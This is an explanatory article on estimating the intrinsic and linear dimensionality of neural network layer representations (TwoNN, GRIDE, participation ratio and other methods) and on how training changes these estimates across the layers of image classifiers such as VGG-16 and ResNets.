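# How training changes the dimensionality of representations across the layers of a neural network

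## What is the dimension of a layer's representation?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each input, which is the layer's representation of that input. Several thousand photographs give several thousand lists, and one can treat each list as a point in a space with one axis per number. The points tend to lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space itself, and statistical methods can estimate how many. The estimate differs from layer to layer and changes during training.

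### How images become clouds of points

The smallest part of a network is the unit, often called a neuron. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. One common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

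*Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy network that sorts pictures of animals. Three of its units stand for paws, a head of hair and a pair of legs, and for one picture their activations are 0.17, 0.76 and 0.98. The unit for "human" has large weights on the hair and the legs. Its weighted sum is about 20, above its threshold of 9, so its activation is positive. The weighted sum for "dog" is below 4, under its threshold of 5, so ReLU sets its activation to zero. Units in real networks seldom stand for anything so easy to name, but their activations are calculated the same way.

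A layer is a group of units that all take their inputs from the layer before. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write the whole step as

$$x^{(\ell)} = \sigma\left(W^{(\ell-1)}x^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell-1)}\right),$$

where $x^{(\ell)}$ is the list of activations in layer $\ell$, $W$ is a table of weights, $b$ is a list of biases and $\sigma$ is the fixed function. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers. The designer of the network decides how many there are and how many units each contains.

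Training sets the weights, which start as small random numbers (*Learning to Play*, 2026). An untrained network therefore already turns every image into activations, but its outputs are unrelated to what the images show. Training requires a set of images with correct labels and a loss, a number measuring how far the network's outputs are from those labels. Gradient descent works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, then moves all the weights a little in that direction. Stochastic gradient descent does the same with a small random batch of images at each step, which makes the steps faster to compute but somewhat noisy.

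A layer with $n$ units turns each image into $n$ activations, which are the coordinates of a point in $n$-dimensional space. A set of $N$ images therefore gives a cloud of $N$ points. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) construct this cloud for each layer in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*. Two images are close together in a layer if they produce nearly the same activations there. In the next layer, the same $N$ images are at different distances from one another, usually in a space with a different number of dimensions. For *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on small pictures of clothing. An image enters this network as 784 pixel values and becomes 25,088 activations. The number of activations then shrinks in stages to 6,272, 1,568, 288, 64 and finally 10, one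 for each type of garment.

### A rolled sheet of paper

Those layer sizes are ambient dimensions. A representation's ambient dimension is the number of units in its layer. Training cannot change it, and it carries no information about how the points are arranged. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, make the same point about brain recordings, where the ambient dimension is the number of cells recorded.

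"Dimension" can also mean intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of coordinates that locally describe the surface on which the points lie. Recanatesi and colleagues illustrate this with a sheet of paper rolled up like a Swiss roll. Locating a spot in the room around the roll takes three coordinates, so the ambient dimension is three. If we treat the paper as having no thickness, locating a spot on it takes only two, the distance along the sheet and the distance across it, so the intrinsic dimension is two. Rolling or crumpling the sheet doesn't change its intrinsic dimension. In *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) scattered 2,500 points over a Swiss roll, estimated the dimension from the distances between neighbouring points, and got 2.01.

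The linear dimension is the number of straight directions over which the points spread. A flat sheet on a table spreads in two. Roll it up and it extends in all three directions of the room, so its linear dimension is now three although the paper is the same. To compute this number one takes the covariance matrix, a table of how the coordinates vary together. Its eigenvalues give the amount of spread along a set of perpendicular straight lines. The rolled sheet therefore has dimension three, two or three, according to whether one means ambient, intrinsic or linear. A few other shapes show how the numbers can part company:

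| Shape in a room | Ambient | Intrinsic | Linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat sheet | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Rolled sheet | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Flat ring | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Warped ring | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Surface of a globe | 3 | 2 | 3 |

*Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) uses the globe as an example. A list of the world's cities might give three coordinates for each city, but latitude and longitude alone hold nearly the same information as all three.

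The linear dimension can exceed the intrinsic dimension only slightly in a three-dimensional room, but it can do so by far more in a layer with thousands of units, because the cloud of points has many more directions to bend into. Ansuini and colleagues measured both in the 4,096-unit last hidden layer of VGG-16, a standard image classifier. They needed about 200 straight directions to account for 90 per cent of the spread but estimated the intrinsic dimension at about 18, which indicates that the cloud is strongly curved.

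Both numbers are needed. Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that the intrinsic dimension reflects which quantities the activity encodes, and that the linear dimension reflects how a circuit then processes them. This makes sense for artificial networks too, since a unit in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of the activity, which measures position along one straight direction.

Mathematicians call such a surface, whatever its dimension, a manifold. The manifold hypothesis is the idea that images and text lie on or near manifolds of low dimension. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, note that the hypothesis is still debated, although many researchers think it partly explains the success of deep learning. We can expect something like it to hold for images, at least, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours,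 so a picture can vary in far fewer ways than it has pixels.

Terminology varies across the literature. Jazayeri and Ostojic use "embedding dimension" for the linear dimension, whereas Ansuini and colleagues use it for the number of units in the layer.

### The thickness of the paper

Real paper has a thickness, so its dimension depends on the scale at which we measure it. To find the dimension, we can count the molecules of paper within a small ball centred on a point inside the sheet. As long as the ball is smaller than the thickness, doubling its radius multiplies the count by eight, as it would in any solid. Once the ball is much wider than the sheet is thick, doubling the radius multiplies the count by only four, because the ball takes in more paper along and across the sheet but none above or below. In general, the count grows like $r^d$, where $r$ is the radius and $d$ is the dimension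 at that scale. The paper is three-dimensional at a thousandth of a millimetre and two-dimensional at a few millimetres. If the ball grows wide enough to take in paper from the next turns of the roll, the dimension appears to go up again.

Noise gives data a kind of thickness, so the estimated dimension depends on the scale at which it is measured. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) drew a one-dimensional spiral with 20,000 points and shifted each point by a small random amount. The estimated dimension was two when the distances between neighbours were smaller than the typical shift, and one when they were more than ten times larger. Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2026) write in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* that almost every real dataset shows this dependence on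 scale, because noise inflates the estimate at short distances and curvature inflates it at long ones. They warn that an estimate quoted without its scale can mislead.

Researchers often do not choose the scale deliberately. A method that uses the distance from each point to its nearest neighbours measures dimension at that distance, which depends on the number of points. Facco and colleagues showed this with a flat plane blurred by slight noise in 20 further directions. Samples of about 1,000 points gave a dimension of two, but larger samples gave higher values because the neighbours were close enough together for the noise to matter. Likewise, in a network layer, the number of images in the sample partly determines how close the nearest neighbours are. It is therefore necessary to distinguish the intrinsic dimension from the estimated dimension, which is the number that a method returns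 for a finite sample.

Recanatesi and colleagues address this problem by measuring dimension at two scales. They estimate local dimension from the distances between nearest neighbours, and global dimension from typical distances across the whole cloud. For the global estimate, they measure distance along the surface, using a method from Granata and Carnevale's *Accurate Estimation of the Intrinsic Dimension Using Graph Distances* (2016). The method links each point to its neighbours and finds the shortest route through the links, so a route between two turns of the roll follows the paper instead of jumping the gap. Real paper has a local dimension of three and a global dimension of two. Ansuini and colleagues, however, call the nearest-neighbour method "global", though Recanatesi and colleagues use it for local dimension, apparently because it gives one figure for the whole cloud.

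### One class or all of them

The dimension also depends on which images go into the cloud. A layer's activations for all the images of a single class, such as handbags, form a class manifold. Recanatesi and colleagues measure each class separately and average the results. Ansuini and colleagues do the same when they follow the dimension through the layers, using 500 images from each of seven categories, but they pool about 2,000 images from all the categories when they compare the last hidden layers of different networks.

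The two procedures can give very different answers. Suppose a network has ten classes and its last hidden layer maps every image of a class to the same point. Each class manifold then has dimension zero. The pooled cloud consists of ten separate points, so its intrinsic dimension is also zero, but its linear dimension can be as high as nine. In this case, the linear dimension of the pooled cloud measures only how the classes are arranged, because there is no variation within them.

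Pooling classes affects a local measure less if the classes lie far apart, because the nearest neighbours of a handbag image are then other handbag images. Schulte and Rügamer cite evidence that common image datasets consist of a separate manifold for each class, and that the estimated dimension varies between classes.

### Two comparisons

Training an image classifier raises the estimated dimension of the representation in the early layers and lowers it in the last layers, compared with the same layers before training. Ansuini et al. and Recanatesi et al. both reported this pattern in 2019, though it has exceptions.

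A network's dimension profile is the curve of estimated dimension plotted against layer depth. The effect of training at a given depth is the difference between the network's profile after training and its profile with random starting weights. This is easy to confuse with the change in dimension from one layer to the next within the trained network. According to Schulte and Rügamer, almost all studies have found that the trained network's profile rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones.

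A rise in dimension across the layers of a trained network is therefore not evidence that training caused it. Recanatesi and colleagues found that the local dimension of a ResNet, a type of image classifier in which layers add to their input as well as transforming it, rose through nearly all the layers before any training. The fall towards the output can also mislead. After training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the ResNet's global dimension showed the usual rise and then fall with depth, but it was higher in every layer than before training. The final layers compressed the representation relative to the layers before them, yet training had expanded it in those same layers, so the terms "expansion" and "compression" are unclear without a stated comparison.

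The early rise is the hardest result to explain. Schulte and Rügamer proved that a layer cannot raise the true intrinsic dimension of its input if it stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor, a condition that almost all standard architectures meet. Yet the estimates rise, so it is unclear what they measure. It is also unclear why training would raise them in the early layers and lower them in the late ones, when the same procedure adjusts all the weights together. Noise in the gradient steps, the labels, or image features unrelated to the labels, such as overall brightness, might be partly responsible. Another open question is whether language models, which process text and have a different architecture, change in the same way. Ansuini and colleagues also found that classifiers with a lower estimated dimension in the last hidden layer made fewer mistakes on new images, but this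 doesn't show whether the low dimension helps or merely accompanies good performance.

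## How is the dimension of a representation estimated?

Counting the points within a growing ball works poorly for high-dimensional clouds because very few pairs of points are close together. According to figures cited by Granata and Carnevale, the method needs about 100,000 points in ten dimensions and 10 billion in twenty. Studies of networks typically use between 500 and 10,000 inputs, so they need methods that work with fewer points.

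### Two neighbours per point

The most common of these methods is TwoNN, short for "two nearest neighbours", which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017. For each point, it uses only the distance $r_1$ to the nearest neighbour and the distance $r_2$ to the second nearest. The ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ is always at least 1.

To see how the ratio depends on the dimension, draw a ball of radius $r_2$ around a point. The only other point inside it is the nearest neighbour. If the points are evenly scattered in this small region, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The ratio exceeds a given value $\mu$ when the nearest neighbour lies within a smaller ball of radius $r_2/\mu$, which takes up a fraction $\mu^{-d}$ of the volume. The probability of a ratio above $\mu$ is therefore $\mu^{-d}$, and the corresponding probability density is

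$$f(\mu) = d\,\mu^{-(d+1)}.$$

Facco and colleagues derived the same formula from the volumes of the shells between successive neighbours. The two distances become more nearly equal as the dimension rises. Half of the points have a ratio above 2 on a line, above 1.41 in two dimensions, and above 1.07 in ten.

The formula does not contain the density of the points. Packing twice as many points into the same region shortens both distances by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. For the same reason, a layer that only doubles every activation does not change the estimate.

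It remains to find the $d$ that best fits the observed ratios. For $N$ points, the probability density of the whole set of ratios is the product of the individual densities, and its logarithm is

$$N \ln d - (d+1)\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i .$$

This is largest where its derivative, $N/d - \sum \ln\mu_i$, equals zero, which gives

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i}.$$

Suppose five points have the ratios 1.05, 1.10, 1.20, 1.35 and 1.60. Their natural logarithms are 0.049, 0.095, 0.182, 0.300 and 0.470, which add up to 1.097. The estimated dimension is 5 divided by 1.097, or about 4.6.

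Five points are far too few for a reliable estimate, as the different results from other versions of the calculation show. *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) puts $N-1$ in the numerator to remove a small bias, which here lowers the estimate to 3.6. Facco and colleagues instead sorted the ratios, found the fraction $F$ of points with a ratio no larger than each one, and plotted $-\ln(1-F)$ against $\ln\mu$. The dimension is the slope of a straight line fitted through the origin. For the five ratios it is about 5.3, leaving out the largest, for which $\ln(1-F)$ is infinite. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) includes a shortcut, $\ln 2/\ln\mu$, which applies where $F$ is one half. Using the middle ratio, 1.20, this gives 3.8.

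These answers converge as the number of points grows. The formulas of Denti and colleagues imply a standard error of about $d/\sqrt{N-2}$ for $N$ points, which is more than half of the estimate for five points but only 4.5 per cent of it for 500. This standard error covers only chance variation, not errors from assumptions that the data may violate.

The main assumption is that the density is roughly constant out to the second neighbour. Facco and colleagues tested a cloud of 2,500 points in 20 dimensions with many outliers, for which the second neighbour can be much further away than the first. The line fit gave a dimension of 6.05, or 22.16 when they discarded the tenth of the points with the largest ratios of second-neighbour to first-neighbour distance. For an evenly filled 14-dimensional cube, the same trimming changed the estimate only from 14.09 to 13.91, and they adopted it as standard.

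The calculation also treats the ratios as independent, although nearby points often share neighbours. Ansuini and colleagues note that using only non-overlapping groups of three points removes this problem but makes little difference in practice.

TwoNN uses only distances between points, so the number of units in the layer has very little effect on the estimate. Ansuini and colleagues placed artificial data of known dimension in a space with 100,000 coordinates and found no significant loss of accuracy. They could process about 10,000 points with 100,000 coordinates in a few seconds on a desktop computer, which made it practical to compare many layers and networks.

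### More distant neighbours

The same reasoning works for any number of neighbours. If $T_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th neighbour, the $k-1$ nearer ones are scattered evenly through a ball of radius $T_k$. In 2004 Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel used this to derive a maximum likelihood estimate for a single point $x$:

$$\hat d(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k(x)}{T_i(x)}\right]^{-1}.$$

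For example, a point with neighbours at distances of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5 has an estimated dimension of 3.9. When $k$ is 2, the formula reduces to $1/\ln\mu$.

Levina and Bickel averaged the estimates from the individual points. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani pointed out in 2005 that it is more consistent with the theory to average the expressions in square brackets and invert the result. With two neighbours, their version is the TwoNN formula. The choice matters when $k$ is small. For the five ratios above, averaging the separate values of $1/\ln\mu$ gives 8.4 instead of 4.6, because the ratio of 1.05 gives a value of 20.5.

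Using more neighbours reduces chance variation, but it makes the neighbourhoods larger, so the density has to be constant over a greater distance. Larger neighbourhoods also overlap more, which makes the ratios less independent.

Denti and colleagues tried to limit the overlap with GRIDE, the generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator. GRIDE compares just two distances per point, as TwoNN does, but the neighbours can be much further away. Usually one is twice as far down the list as the other, for example the 20th and the 40th. If $\mu$ is now the distance to neighbour $2k$ divided by the distance to neighbour $k$, its density is

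$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d-1)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)\,\mu^{(2k-1)d+1}},$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a standard function that here makes the probabilities add up to one. For $k=1$ this is the TwoNN density. There is no simple formula for the best $d$ when $k$ is larger, but a computer can find it easily because the likelihood has a single peak.

The benefit is clearest with noisy data. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points along a spiral, which has a true dimension of 1, and added noise in all three directions of the surrounding space. They obtained these estimates:

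| Neighbours compared | Estimated dimension |
| --- | --- |
| 1st and 2nd (TwoNN) | 2.99 |
| 2nd and 4th | 3.01 |
| 100th and 200th | 2.70 |
| 250th and 500th | 1.56 |
| 750th and 1,500th | 1.00 |

Discarding points at random also lets TwoNN estimate dimension at larger distances, but this wastes data. TwoNN estimated a dimension of 1.7 from only five of the 5,000 spiral points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.7 to 4.4.

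Unlike the spiral's, a layer's true dimension is unknown, so a researcher has to choose the distance at which to estimate it. Researchers usually look for a plateau, a range of distances over which the estimate stays nearly constant. Facco and colleagues did this with 1,032 images of the handwritten digit 2. The estimate levelled off at 13.4 for samples of 300 to 500 images, and they judged that using all the images would overestimate the dimension because of noise.

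A low estimate at a single large distance is not enough to show that the data have a low dimension. Denti and colleagues tested evenly filled cubes of two to ten dimensions and found that, whatever the true dimension, the estimates fell towards 1 as the neighbourhoods grew to include the whole sample. The last row of the table is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, although GRIDE did level off near the correct dimension on a longer spiral with less noise.

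Researchers also handle the choice of neighbourhood size differently. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, varied $k$ for every combination of model, text collection and layer, then picked a plateau in the dimension estimate by eye. Schulte and Rügamer averaged six versions of GRIDE, from the 1st and 2nd neighbours up to the 32nd and 64th. Two published curves for the same language model could differ for this reason alone. Di Noia and colleagues (2026) developed a method intended to select the neighbourhood automatically.

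### Distances across the whole cloud

Recanatesi and colleagues estimated global dimension using the method of Granata and Carnevale, which relies on medium distances between data points. Even a small sample contains many such distances.

One method estimates dimension from the shortest paths through a graph that links neighbouring points. If each point has too many links, the paths cut between separate folds of the surface and the estimate comes out too high. With too few, the graph breaks into pieces. Recanatesi and colleagues used 20 links per point.

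Next, one plots how common each distance is. The curve rises to a peak and falls again, and its shape depends on the dimension. Granata and Carnevale compare it with the curve for a hypersphere, which is the surface of a ball in any number of dimensions. The surface of a globe is the two-dimensional case. Starting from the north pole, the places at a distance $r$ form a circle of latitude. On a globe of radius 1 its length is proportional to $\sin r$, which is greatest at the equator, where $r$ is $\pi/2$. On a $D$-dimensional hypersphere the corresponding formula is

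$$p(r) = C\,\sin^{D-1} r,$$

where $C$ is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The peak gets narrower as $D$ increases. Halfway from zero to the peak, the curve has 71 per cent of its maximum height if $D$ is 2, but only 4 per cent if $D$ is 10.

The last step is to rescale the measured distances so that their peak is also at $\pi/2$ and find the $D$ for which the two curves match best. Granata and Carnevale fit the part to the left of the peak, because the part to the right depends heavily on the overall shape of the cloud. Recanatesi and colleagues fit the section from one standard deviation below the peak to half a standard deviation above it.

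Real data do not lie on a hypersphere, so the method depends on the left-hand part being similar for other shapes. Granata and Carnevale tested this with 10,000 points from each shape. When the true dimension was 10, they estimated 10.2 for a cube, 10.6 for a solid ball and 9.3 for a Gaussian cloud, which is dense in the middle and thins out gradually. When it was 20, they estimated 21.5, 23.7 and 18.1. The method can therefore overestimate or underestimate the dimension, depending on the shape of the data, which is unknown for a real layer.

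The results can differ greatly from those of nearest-neighbour methods. For images of the digit 2, Granata and Carnevale estimated a dimension of about 5, while earlier local estimates were between 12 and 14. They concluded that the local estimates were probably too high. Alternatively, handwriting may vary in about five major ways and many minor ones, in which case both estimates are reasonable at their own scale.

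### Counting straight directions

Linear measures start from the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along directions called the principal components. If we simply counted the eigenvalues above zero, a direction with almost no variance would count as much as the largest one. The participation ratio is a softer count:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

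Ten equal eigenvalues give a participation ratio of 10. If one eigenvalue is 100 and nine are 1, the sum is 109 and the sum of the squares is 10,009, so the participation ratio is $109^2/10{,}009$, or 1.19, only 0.19 more than for the large eigenvalue alone. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, note that if the participation ratio is 30, for example, the 30 largest components typically account for 70 to 80 per cent of the variance.

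The effective rank uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is divided. It equals $\exp(-\sum p_i \ln p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the $i$-th value divided by the sum of all the values. In the standard definition, these values are the singular values of the table of activations, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Schulte and Rügamer use the eigenvalues themselves. Taking square roots makes the values more equal, so the two versions can give very different results.

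A third approach is to count how many components, starting with the largest, it takes to reach a chosen share of the variance. Ansuini and colleagues chose 90 per cent. They found no clear gap between large and small eigenvalues that would have suggested a natural cut-off, and called their threshold "ad hoc". All of these measures give different answers for the uneven example:

| Measure | One eigenvalue of 100, nine of 1 | Ten equal eigenvalues |
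| --- | --- | --- |
| Participation ratio | 1.19 | 10 |
| Exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues | 1.6 | 10 |
| Effective rank (from singular values) | 5.7 | 10 |
| Components for 90% of the variance | 1 | 9 |
| Components for 99% of the variance | 9 | 10 |
| Eigenvalues above zero | 10 | 10 |

Most researchers subtract each unit's average activation before estimating dimension, because otherwise the data's distance from the origin can appear as one very large direction. Some also rescale every unit to have the same variance, which gives units that vary little as much weight as units that vary a lot. Ansuini and colleagues did this, but report qualitatively similar results without it.

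### Errors from too few points

TwoNN is fairly accurate up to a true dimension of about 20. Above that it tends to underestimate the dimension, and Ansuini and colleagues advise treating estimates over 20 as lower bounds.

Estimates based on ratios of neighbour distances tend to be too low in high dimensions, because a finite sample fills the space sparsely. If 5,000 points are scattered evenly in a ball of radius 1, the nearest neighbour of a point at the centre is about 0.014 away in two dimensions and about 0.84 away in fifty, so in fifty dimensions the "local" neighbourhood reaches most of the way to the edge. Also, 99.5 per cent of the points in the fifty-dimensional ball lie in the outer tenth of its radius, and their neighbourhoods extend past the edge, where there are no points. The number of neighbours within a distance $r$ therefore grows more slowly than $r^d$, where $d$ is the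 true dimension. This makes the ratios larger than expected for $d$ dimensions, which lowers the estimate.

The calculation is also more sensitive to such errors in high dimensions. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) gives the average ratio as $d/(d-1)$, which is 1.25 in five dimensions but only 1.01 in a hundred. If some distortion adds 0.01 to the average of $\ln\mu$, the estimate falls from 5 to about 4.8 in five dimensions, and from 100 to 50 in a hundred.

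Schulte and Rügamer measured the error of TwoNN and of the Levina–Bickel estimate with 20 neighbours in simulations published in 2026. For each dimension, they drew 20 samples of 5,000 points spread evenly through a ball. Both estimates fell further below the true dimension as it increased, and changing the number of neighbours did not fix this. Changing the ambient dimension while keeping the true dimension at 50 made little difference. Facco and colleagues had reported overestimates for cubes and Gaussian clouds, which they attributed to sharp boundaries. These overestimates are hard to reconcile with Schulte and Rügamer's later results.

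In *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data*, Erba, Gherardi and Rotondo (2019) argue that every estimator existing at the time was unreliable when neighbourhoods contained too few points. They propose an estimator that uses the flat space touching the surface at each point.

The participation ratio has a similar problem. With $P$ inputs and $Q$ recorded units, Chun and colleagues found that the ordinary calculation gives approximately

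$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}},$$

where the true value is the one for unlimited inputs and units. The approximation assumes that all three quantities are large and that activity is spread evenly over inputs and units. In brain research $Q$ matters because electrodes reach only some of the cells. In an artificial network we can record the entire layer, and if that layer is all we want to describe, we can drop the $1/Q$ term. A layer with a true participation ratio of 100 then appears to have 83 with 500 images and 33 with 50 images. If the true value is 1,000, then 500 images give only 333.

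The error comes from terms in the calculation that multiply an input's activations by themselves. Chun and colleagues correct it by averaging only over combinations of different inputs and, where necessary, different units. A small bias remains because the result is a ratio of two estimates. They tested the correction on artificial data, brain recordings and a language model, and report that the results no longer depended on the sample size. Most older network studies predate the correction, so their participation ratios are probably too low wherever the true value was not much smaller than the number of inputs.

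### Which numbers can be compared

The safest comparison is between the same layer before and after training, with the same images, estimator and settings. This keeps the ambient dimension and sample size fixed, but the bias can still differ because it depends on the true dimension and on how the points are arranged, both of which training can change. The fall in the last layers is easier to interpret than the rise in the early ones. A drop from 15 to 10 lies within the range where TwoNN works well, while a rise from 60 to 100 lies outside it and could reflect a change in the bias as well as in the dimension.

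Comparing different layers is riskier. Many authors accept that high estimates fall below the true dimension, but still rely on how the estimates change across layers. That requires the bias to be consistent from layer to layer. Schulte and Rügamer argue that it cannot be, since the estimates rise where they prove the true dimension cannot increase.

TwoNN, the Levina–Bickel estimator and GRIDE all estimate the same quantity, as Schulte and Rügamer show, so they should agree on a large, clean sample. If they disagree, either the dimension varies with distance or at least one of them is biased. TwoNN is independent of the sample size, as Chun and colleagues describe it, only if the dimension is the same at every distance. The global estimate can differ from all three without any of them being wrong, and is best compared only with other global estimates.

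Linear and intrinsic measures also should not be compared directly. The number of eigenvalues above zero cannot be smaller than the intrinsic dimension, but the participation ratio can. A flat ten-dimensional cloud with the uneven eigenvalues in the table has an intrinsic dimension of 10 and a participation ratio of 1.19. If training stretched one direction of an evenly spread cloud until it had this shape, the participation ratio would fall from 10 to 1.19, but the true intrinsic dimension would stay at 10. The TwoNN estimate might also fall if the stretching left the points so far apart that most nearest neighbours lay along the stretched direction, because the points would then look as if they lay on a line.

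## What does training change in image classifiers?

Only a few studies have measured the dimensionality of the same layers before and after training. Many more have measured only trained networks, so they cannot show how much of the variation in dimensionality across layers comes from training.

### Two small classifiers

Recanatesi and colleagues trained two networks. The first was a convolutional network, whose early layers apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. It was trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of ten types of garment, and classified 90.96 per cent of the test images correctly. The second, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, reached 87.6 per cent. This ResNet receives each image as 3,072 numbers and turns it into 16,384 activations. Its later layers have 8,192, 4,096, 64 and 10 units.

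They chose architectures whose layers stay the same size for as long as possible, since a change in size might affect the estimates. They also trained a version of the clothing network with twice as many units in each layer. Its accuracy was 2.1 per cent higher, but the estimated dimensions differed only slightly.

In both networks, training slightly raised the local dimension (averaged over the ten classes) in the first layers and clearly lowered it in the last layers. The global dimension changed in the same way in the clothing network.

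In the ResNet, training raised the global dimension of every layer, including the last ones, where it lowered the local dimension. Whether training compresses those last layers therefore depends on the distance at which we measure. The two estimates were far apart before training and nearly equal afterwards. Recanatesi and colleagues suggest that an untrained ResNet mainly extracts features that matter among close neighbours, and that training makes these features matter across the whole cloud of points. Their evidence is the gap between the estimates, so their suggestion is closer to a description of the result than an explanation.

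The estimates were on the order of ten, low enough for nearest-neighbour methods to be fairly accurate. The early rise in local dimension is therefore unlikely to come only from the bias these methods have in high dimensions. The rise is small, though, and the error bars show only variation between classes, so we can't tell how much it would differ between training runs.

### A flat profile becomes a hump

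Ansuini and colleagues found a much larger change in VGG-16. They took 500 images from each of seven categories (koalas, butterflies and five kinds of dog) in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in about 1,000 categories. With random weights, the estimated dimension was almost the same in every layer. In the trained network, it rose steeply through the early layers and then fell towards the output. Training had greatly raised the estimated dimension in the middle layers and lowered it in the last hidden layer.

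Layer size does not explain this hump. VGG-16 contains pooling layers, which shrink the representation by keeping only the largest activation in each small patch. The number of units falls from 802,816 in the first pooling layer to 401,408 in the second, but the estimated dimension kept rising after the number of units had begun to fall. The untrained network has the same layer sizes and no hump.

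It is unclear why the early rise was slight in one study and large in the other. Part of the reason is probably that photographs of dogs and butterflies vary in more ways than small pictures of clothing. The estimator may also contribute, since TwoNN is reliable only up to about 20 and its estimates in the middle of VGG-16 were far higher. Only the small changes in the early rise were therefore measured in the range where the estimator works well. The fall to about 18 in the last hidden layer is better supported.

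A linear measure showed no comparable change. Ansuini and colleagues also counted the principal components needed for 90 per cent of the variance, and the profile of this count had much the same shape in trained and untrained VGG-16 networks. The number of images may have hidden some differences, because 500 images can vary in at most 499 independent directions, so the count could not exceed 499 in either network. This limit can't be the whole reason, since the count in the last hidden layer of the trained network was only about 200.

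### The first few epochs

To see when the hump appears, Ansuini and colleagues followed a version of VGG-16 through 300 epochs (passes through all the training images) on CIFAR-10, using 500 images from each of the ten classes. The profile was again flat at the start. During training, it rose in the early and middle layers and fell in the last ones.

Ansuini and colleagues then repeated the training with smaller steps and measured more often. In the last hidden layer, the estimated dimension dropped sharply and then slowly increased during the first few epochs. Earlier work had linked such an increase to overfitting, in which a network fits its training images but does worse on new ones, but this network did not overfit substantially. They describe the run as exploratory and think the trend probably depends on the architecture and the dataset. Still, measuring only before and after training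 can miss a change of direction in between.

Doimo repeated this comparison in more detail with ResNet-152, trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs. He used 90,000 images, 300 from each of 300 categories, and pooled them into one set of points. He estimated the dimension with GRIDE from the second and fourth nearest neighbours, before training and at six points during it.

Before training, the estimated dimensionality fell with depth instead of staying flat. After the first convolution, it dropped from 45 to 18. Within the first 8 to 13 epochs of training, it rose sharply to its peak in all the layers, and the hump appeared. For the rest of training, which was most of the training time, the estimate stayed about the same in the first 10 to 30 layers and slowly decreased in the layers towards the output.

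The late layers therefore expanded before they were compressed. Doimo estimates that the trained network's output has a dimension of about 20, which is no lower than the untrained network's 18. The compression near the output is clear if we compare the end of training with about the tenth epoch, but it may disappear if we compare the end with the beginning. A study that saves its first checkpoint after some training would show only the decrease.

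In *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Yadav (2026) followed 11 networks through 50 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 and computed the participation ratio of their layers. The earliest checkpoint came after the first epoch, so the trained networks can't be compared with untrained ones. At the end of training, the participation ratio of the output ranged from 1.9 to 4.2 and was generally higher in the more accurate networks. Ansuini and colleagues, who used a nearest-neighbour estimate of dimensionality instead, found lower values in more accurate networks.

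Magai and Ayzenberg (2022), in *Topology and geometry of data manifold in deep learning*, also tracked four types of network during training on CIFAR-10. They fixed the width of every block at 128, which removes any effect of ambient dimension, and analysed 300 images of each class at a time. Their estimator starts from the shortest tree of straight links that joins all the points. For $n$ points on a $d$-dimensional surface, the total length of this tree grows like

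$$n^{(d-1)/d},$$

so it grows like $\sqrt{n}$ on a flat sheet and like $n^{0.9}$ in ten dimensions. Measuring the length for samples of different sizes gives an estimate of $d$.

Magai and Ayzenberg found that the tree became shorter at all depths during training. The fall in length began in the first blocks of a ResNet, and around the middle of MobileNetV2 and SE-ResNet. This shows that the points of a class move closer together, which could happen with or without a change in dimension. For example, if a layer halves all its activations, the tree becomes half as long but the dimension stays the same. The shorter tree is therefore not evidence against an early expansion in dimension.

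### Trained networks on a common scale

The before-and-after comparisons cover only a few networks. To find out whether the hump is common, Ansuini and colleagues used the same seven categories to measure 14 classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. These were AlexNet (an influential eight-layer network from 2012), eight versions of VGG with 11 to 19 layers, and five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers.

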